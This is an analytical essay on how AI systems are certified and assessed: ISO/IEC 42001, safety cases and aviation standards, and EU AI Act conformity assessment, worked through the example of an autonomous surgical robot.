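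That page's title comes from a September 2026 order by President Trump that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). In November, NIST (2026) used the new term in a draft guide to attacks on machine-learning systems, particularly agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Schlenoff noted in a keynote to an American standards conference that no consensus standards for agents existed yet, although an initiative to develop them had begun in February.

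NIST has also moved towards testing performance. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described a service that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. If developers cannot train on the test questions, a high grade is better evidence of skill. A licensing authority would still have to decide which grade was good enough for surgery.

### Whether certified companies make safer products

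The best argument for these standards is that they make someone answerable. After an injury, an investigator could learn from the company's records who approved the robot's software, what test results that person had seen and whether earlier complaints had reached them. Without those records, the investigator might have only the engineers' memories. The standards also provide a common vocabulary, which helps hospitals compare suppliers and helps suppliers explain a robot's limits. And because a certificate covers how a company handles changes, a software update doesn't automatically make it obsolete.

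Critics object that a company can follow a careful process and still make a poor product. Evidence could partly settle how much this matters, but AI management certificates are too new to have a long record. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and later that year BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) still described "a new certification market". Older management system standards offer better evidence, though none of it concerns AI.

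The most encouraging result comes from workplace safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) compared American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a former standard for managing workers' health and safety, with similar uncertified ones. Workplaces that were already safer were more likely to seek certification. Certification was also followed by a fall of about 20% in injuries and illnesses, so it seems to have both identified safer employers and made them safer.

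The evidence is weaker for outcomes further from what the standard manages. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar firms that had not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters survived longer and grew faster, but their workers' injury records changed little. A surgical robot's fatal errors may be a harder case still, because workplace injuries are common enough for a manager to notice a trend, whereas the robot's maker could go years without seeing a rare fatal fault.

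In a notorious medical device case, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants under a quality system that the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never had the implants tested. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company had been using industrial silicone. This was deliberate fraud, which an honest robot maker would not commit, but laboratory tests on implants taken from the shelves could have exposed it without relying on the company's records.

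On balance, it is reasonable to require a company to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it makes surgical robots, but the certificate is a poor basis for approving a particular robot for surgery. Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2026), published the European version of ISO/IEC 42001 in May, although the EU's AI Act has its own quality-management standard, EN 18286.

### Safety cases and aviation standards

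Some industries require, or are developing, evidence about the system itself. Developers who follow UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standards organisation UL published the standard in 2020, mainly for self-driving cars, and added autonomous trucks in the third edition in 2023.

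A safety case for the surgical robot would start with a claim, such as that it can remove an inflamed appendix from an adult, in a hospital with a surgeon on call, with no more than a stated rate of serious complications. The developer would break this into smaller claims, such as that the robot recognises the appendix, that it stops when it is unsure, and that a power cut leaves the patient safe. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results, and reasons to think that evidence is sufficient. UL 4600 lists hazards and weaknesses that the argument has to address, and it requires an independent assessment. After release, the developer monitors whether the assumptions still hold. If the safety case assumed that a surgeon would arrive within two minutes and surgeons are taking ten, the argument fails even if nobody has been hurt.

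UL 4600 doesn't set the acceptable complication rate either, but unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it requires the developer to state one and defend it for a specific robot. An assessor can then see that 300 operations do not support the claim.

Safety cases can still go wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fatal danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. They treated the work as paperwork. An independent assessor is useful only if they are willing to look for reasons the safety case might be wrong.

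Aviation also has numerical targets. For large airliners, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take some three billion hours without such a failure, so aviation relies on backup systems and strict control of design. Engineers trace conventional flight software back to written requirements and test each part. They cannot do this with a neural network, because no one wrote its millions of numerical settings individually.

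In 2025, SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, were still drafting a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, to fill this gap. The draft concentrates on whether the training data cover the conditions in which the system will fly, and whether the trained model still behaves as intended on the aircraft's computer. The first edition is meant for models that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze before flight, so it would not cover a system that keeps learning in the air.

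## Taking a system through conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment, based on evidence about the system, before putting it on the market or into service. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. High-risk systems are those that the act subjects to detailed requirements.

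The act became law in August 2024, but its high-risk rules did not yet apply in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July and in force since 27 July, postponed them because standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The rules for the uses listed in the act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I start on 2 August 2028.

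Systems already on sale by then are exempt from the new rules until their design changes significantly, though the exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A company that sold its first surgical robot in July 2028 could keep selling identical ones to private hospitals without meeting the AI Act's requirements. The robots would still need approval under medical device law.

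### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. To qualify through the product, the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the relevant product law must require an outside body to assess that product. A system also qualifies if its use appears in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. A provider can still argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but must then document its reasoning and register the system.

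The robot that removes appendixes is high-risk under the product test. EU law sorts medical devices into four classes and generally requires a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated, to assess any device above the lowest class. A robot that operates on patients on its own is well above that class. The European Commission's *AI Act* page uses AI in robot-assisted surgery as its example of a safety component.

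The 2026 amendments narrowed that term. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or non-safety quality control does not qualify. But the European Union kept a second test, under which any system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component. The definition therefore excludes software that orders the robot's spare parts but includes the model that tells the appendix from the bowel, even if the maker markets it as "user assistance". People will argue about cases in between, such as software that predicts when a blade needs replacing.

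The law firm's application is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers AI that a court, or someone acting for it, uses to research facts and law and apply the law to a case, along with similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It does not mention advice to clients. The entry on essential services does not apply either, because it concerns authorities that decide who receives benefits, not advisers who help people apply. No product law in Annex I covers legal advice.

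The same model would be high-risk if a judge used it to prepare a ruling but not if a tenant used it to fight an eviction. One reason for the difference is that a judge's decision binds people who never chose the software. But the judge is also much better placed than the tenant to notice a mistake. In the tenant's case, the firm would have lighter duties, such as telling clients that they are dealing with a machine, and national rules on legal practice would still apply.

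### Cars, aircraft and machinery

Cars and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I, so they are regulated mainly under their own laws, and an airliner's AI does not go through the AI Act's assessment. Instead, the Commission must take the act's requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules. The 2026 amendments extended that duty to several more parts of aviation law. Vehicle approval works in a similar way.

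Until July 2026 machinery was in Section A, where the AI Act applies alongside the product law. A factory robot with an AI system for detecting nearby workers would have had to satisfy both. The European Union moved machinery to Section B and told the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. This is a firmer instruction than the one for aviation, where the Commission need only take the technical requirements into account.

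EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will avoid separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine.

The AI100 panel favoured separate rules for each industry, and the EU largely does this for vehicles, aircraft and machines. The AI Act provides a common list of topics, and specialists in each industry decide what the requirements mean for a braking system or a robotic arm.

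### The requirements

For systems that remain under the act, Articles 8 to 15 set the technical requirements. The robot's maker must identify risks and reduce them throughout the robot's life, use training and test data that represent the patients it will treat, and keep technical documentation. The robot must record events automatically and come with instructions that state its limits. It must also allow human oversight and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

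Article 9 requires the maker to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the robot's intended purpose, then test the robot against them. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The act sets no complication rate for an appendectomy, so the maker answers Calo's question about what threshold is enough by proposing a rate and defending it.

Article 14 is hard to apply to a fully autonomous surgical robot. The robot must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it works, which includes understanding its limitations and being able to interrupt it. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk and the robot's autonomy, and hospitals must assign it to people with suitable competence and training. In a remote clinic without a surgeon, a nurse could press a stop button, but stopping halfway through an operation may be as dangerous as continuing. A maker selling to such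 clinics would have to show that the robot can leave the patient stable when it stops, or arrange for a surgeon to supervise remotely.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system covering design, testing, data, incident reporting and responsibility within the company. A device maker can build these into the quality system that medical device law already requires.

The act also addresses the AI100 panel's worry about components. If the maker buys its vision model from another company, the two must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The maker remains responsible for the whole robot, so the assessment covers the components to the extent that the act's requirements make necessary.

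### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, the provider assesses its own system for most Annex III uses, without an outside body. The act calls this procedure internal control. The provider checks its quality system and technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise they need a notified body.

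Products in Section A of Annex I go through their own sector's procedure, with the AI requirements added. A medical device assessor therefore examines the robot's AI as part of the device. The assessor has much broader powers than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. Where necessary, it can have full access to the training and test data, and it can demand further tests or run its own. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model's parameters. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the maker must retrain the model before applying again.

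An assessor who doubted that 300 supervised operations were enough could therefore ask for more. Device law also requires clinical evidence. The robot probably belongs in the highest risk class, which includes treatment devices whose built-in diagnosis largely determines how they treat the patient, and makers of devices in that class must normally run a clinical investigation. Device law, which the EU rewrote after the breast-implant scandal, also requires the notified body to visit the maker unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the device.

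This route depends on assessors who understand both surgery and machine learning. In 2025 about 50 notified bodies could assess medical devices, but their experience with AI varied. The European Union lets these bodies assess AI requirements under their existing status if earlier checks covered their independence and competence and they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It has also created codes that specify what each body is qualified to assess. A body assessing the robot might need one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images and video. Agentic AI comes under a code for emerging technologies. The codes directly address the panel's fear of examiners without technical knowledge, but they are untested.

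Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, and the 2026 amendments confirm that adding high-risk AI to a product does not remove this option. But the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements, and no such set of standards existed in October 2026.

### EN 18286 and the missing standards

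Harmonised standards are European standards that the European Commission requests to support EU laws. When the EU's Official Journal cites one, anyone who follows it gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authorities then bear the burden of showing that the product does not comply. Providers may comply in other ways, but must then show that they meet the requirements.

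The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after its citation in the Official Journal.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard especially to Article 17. In an account of the draft, Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, lists what it had to cover:

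- a strategy for complying with the act, including how to handle changes to a system
- procedures for design, testing and data
- risk management and monitoring after sale
- reports of serious incidents and communication with authorities
- records, resources and the responsibilities of managers and staff

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably done some of this work, and the draft compared the two structures. But the certificate gives no presumption of conformity. The European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality system the act requires. In EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with the act. According to Smith, EN 18286 therefore cannot let providers pick from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Publishing a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of conformity, because a standard carries legal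 weight only after the Official Journal cites it.

EN 18286 also covers the part of the act that deals least with the robot itself. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published in Luxembourg in July, lists drafts in progress on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, data sets and conformity assessment. Another draft, on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, would be especially useful for a robot that has to recognise an appendix. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, still described every standard except EN 18286 as under development.

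The Commission's original deadline for the standards was April 2025. That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts, aiming to make them available by the end of 2026. Faster drafting is a problem if it leaves fewer people able to follow the decisions. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about the process. Openness matters because a standard on accuracy or oversight could settle questions that the act leaves open, such as how much evidence a tester needs.

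### From the CE mark to the next version

Once the robot passes, its maker signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for it. A single declaration can cover both the AI Act and medical device law. The maker then applies the CE mark, which shows that a product meets the relevant EU requirements, with the notified body's number beside it. The robot goes into the EU database for medical devices, while providers of most Annex III systems enter them in a separate EU database.

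The maker must keep collecting evidence from use and correct any problems it finds. Under the AI Act, it must report most serious incidents within 15 days, and deaths within 10. Deaths and injuries involving a medical device go through the device-reporting system instead, so the maker doesn't have to report the same incident twice.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the act, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the technical requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

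A surgical robot would need a new AI Act assessment if its maker taught it to remove gall bladders, because that is a new purpose, but not if the maker only changed the colour of a warning light. Retraining the robot's vision model to cope better with unusual anatomy is a harder case because it may have side effects. If the maker described the retraining in its original documentation, with limits on how performance may change and tests that each version must pass, it can release the new version without a new AI Act assessment. Medical device law may still require the notified body to approve the change. The FDA accepts similar plans for AI devices in the United States.

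This is a sensible way to handle software that changes every few weeks, provided the plan is specific. A promise to "improve performance" would cover almost any change. Good tests for surgical software are also hard to write. The maker could run each new version on recordings of 3,000 past operations, which would reveal a decline in its ability to recognise an appendix. But recordings cannot show what happens after the new version makes a cut that the old one would not have made.

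### Too little checking or too much paperwork

In 2021 the EU's data-protection authorities argued, in a joint opinion on the draft act, that an outside body should generally assess high-risk AI before sale. The final act requires outside assessment in fewer cases. According to its preamble, such assessment should start on a limited scale because professional certifiers had little experience outside product safety, where the risks are different. The Commission can extend it to other Annex III uses. Meanwhile, authorities can demand a provider's documentation, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company).

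That reply is reasonable for software that sorts job applications, where few qualified assessors exist and an authority can often correct a mistake later. It is weaker for safety-critical uses. Annex III includes AI safety components in water, gas and electricity supply, and systems that dispatch ambulances. Providers assess these systems themselves, although a failure could kill more people than a faulty surgical robot. An authority may have no reason to check a system until something goes wrong, and fines come after the harm. Extending outside assessment to these uses first would put the scarce assessors where they are most useful.

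Others think the act is already too demanding. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". The Commission estimates the additional cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

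These sums would matter little to a company already paying for a clinical investigation of a surgical robot, but they could stop a start-up with one inexpensive product. The European Union has responded by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized companies and telling the Commission to identify requirements it can limit where product law already gives equal protection. Raposo is right that most of the core duties survived, but a careful maker of safety-critical systems would carry out many of them anyway, such as testing against a threshold set in advance. Both complaints can be true, since a provider can spend heavily on documents that no independent expert reads before release.

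### Permission to sell and permission to practise

A robot that completes the procedure can go on sale in all 27 member states without a separate product assessment in each, which settles part of the 2016 panel's question about "where". Completing the procedure does not license the robot, its maker or the hospital to practise surgery. EU device law expressly leaves national law to decide which professionals and institutions may use particular devices. One country could let a CE-marked robot operate under remote supervision while its neighbour required a licensed surgeon at the table for the same machine.
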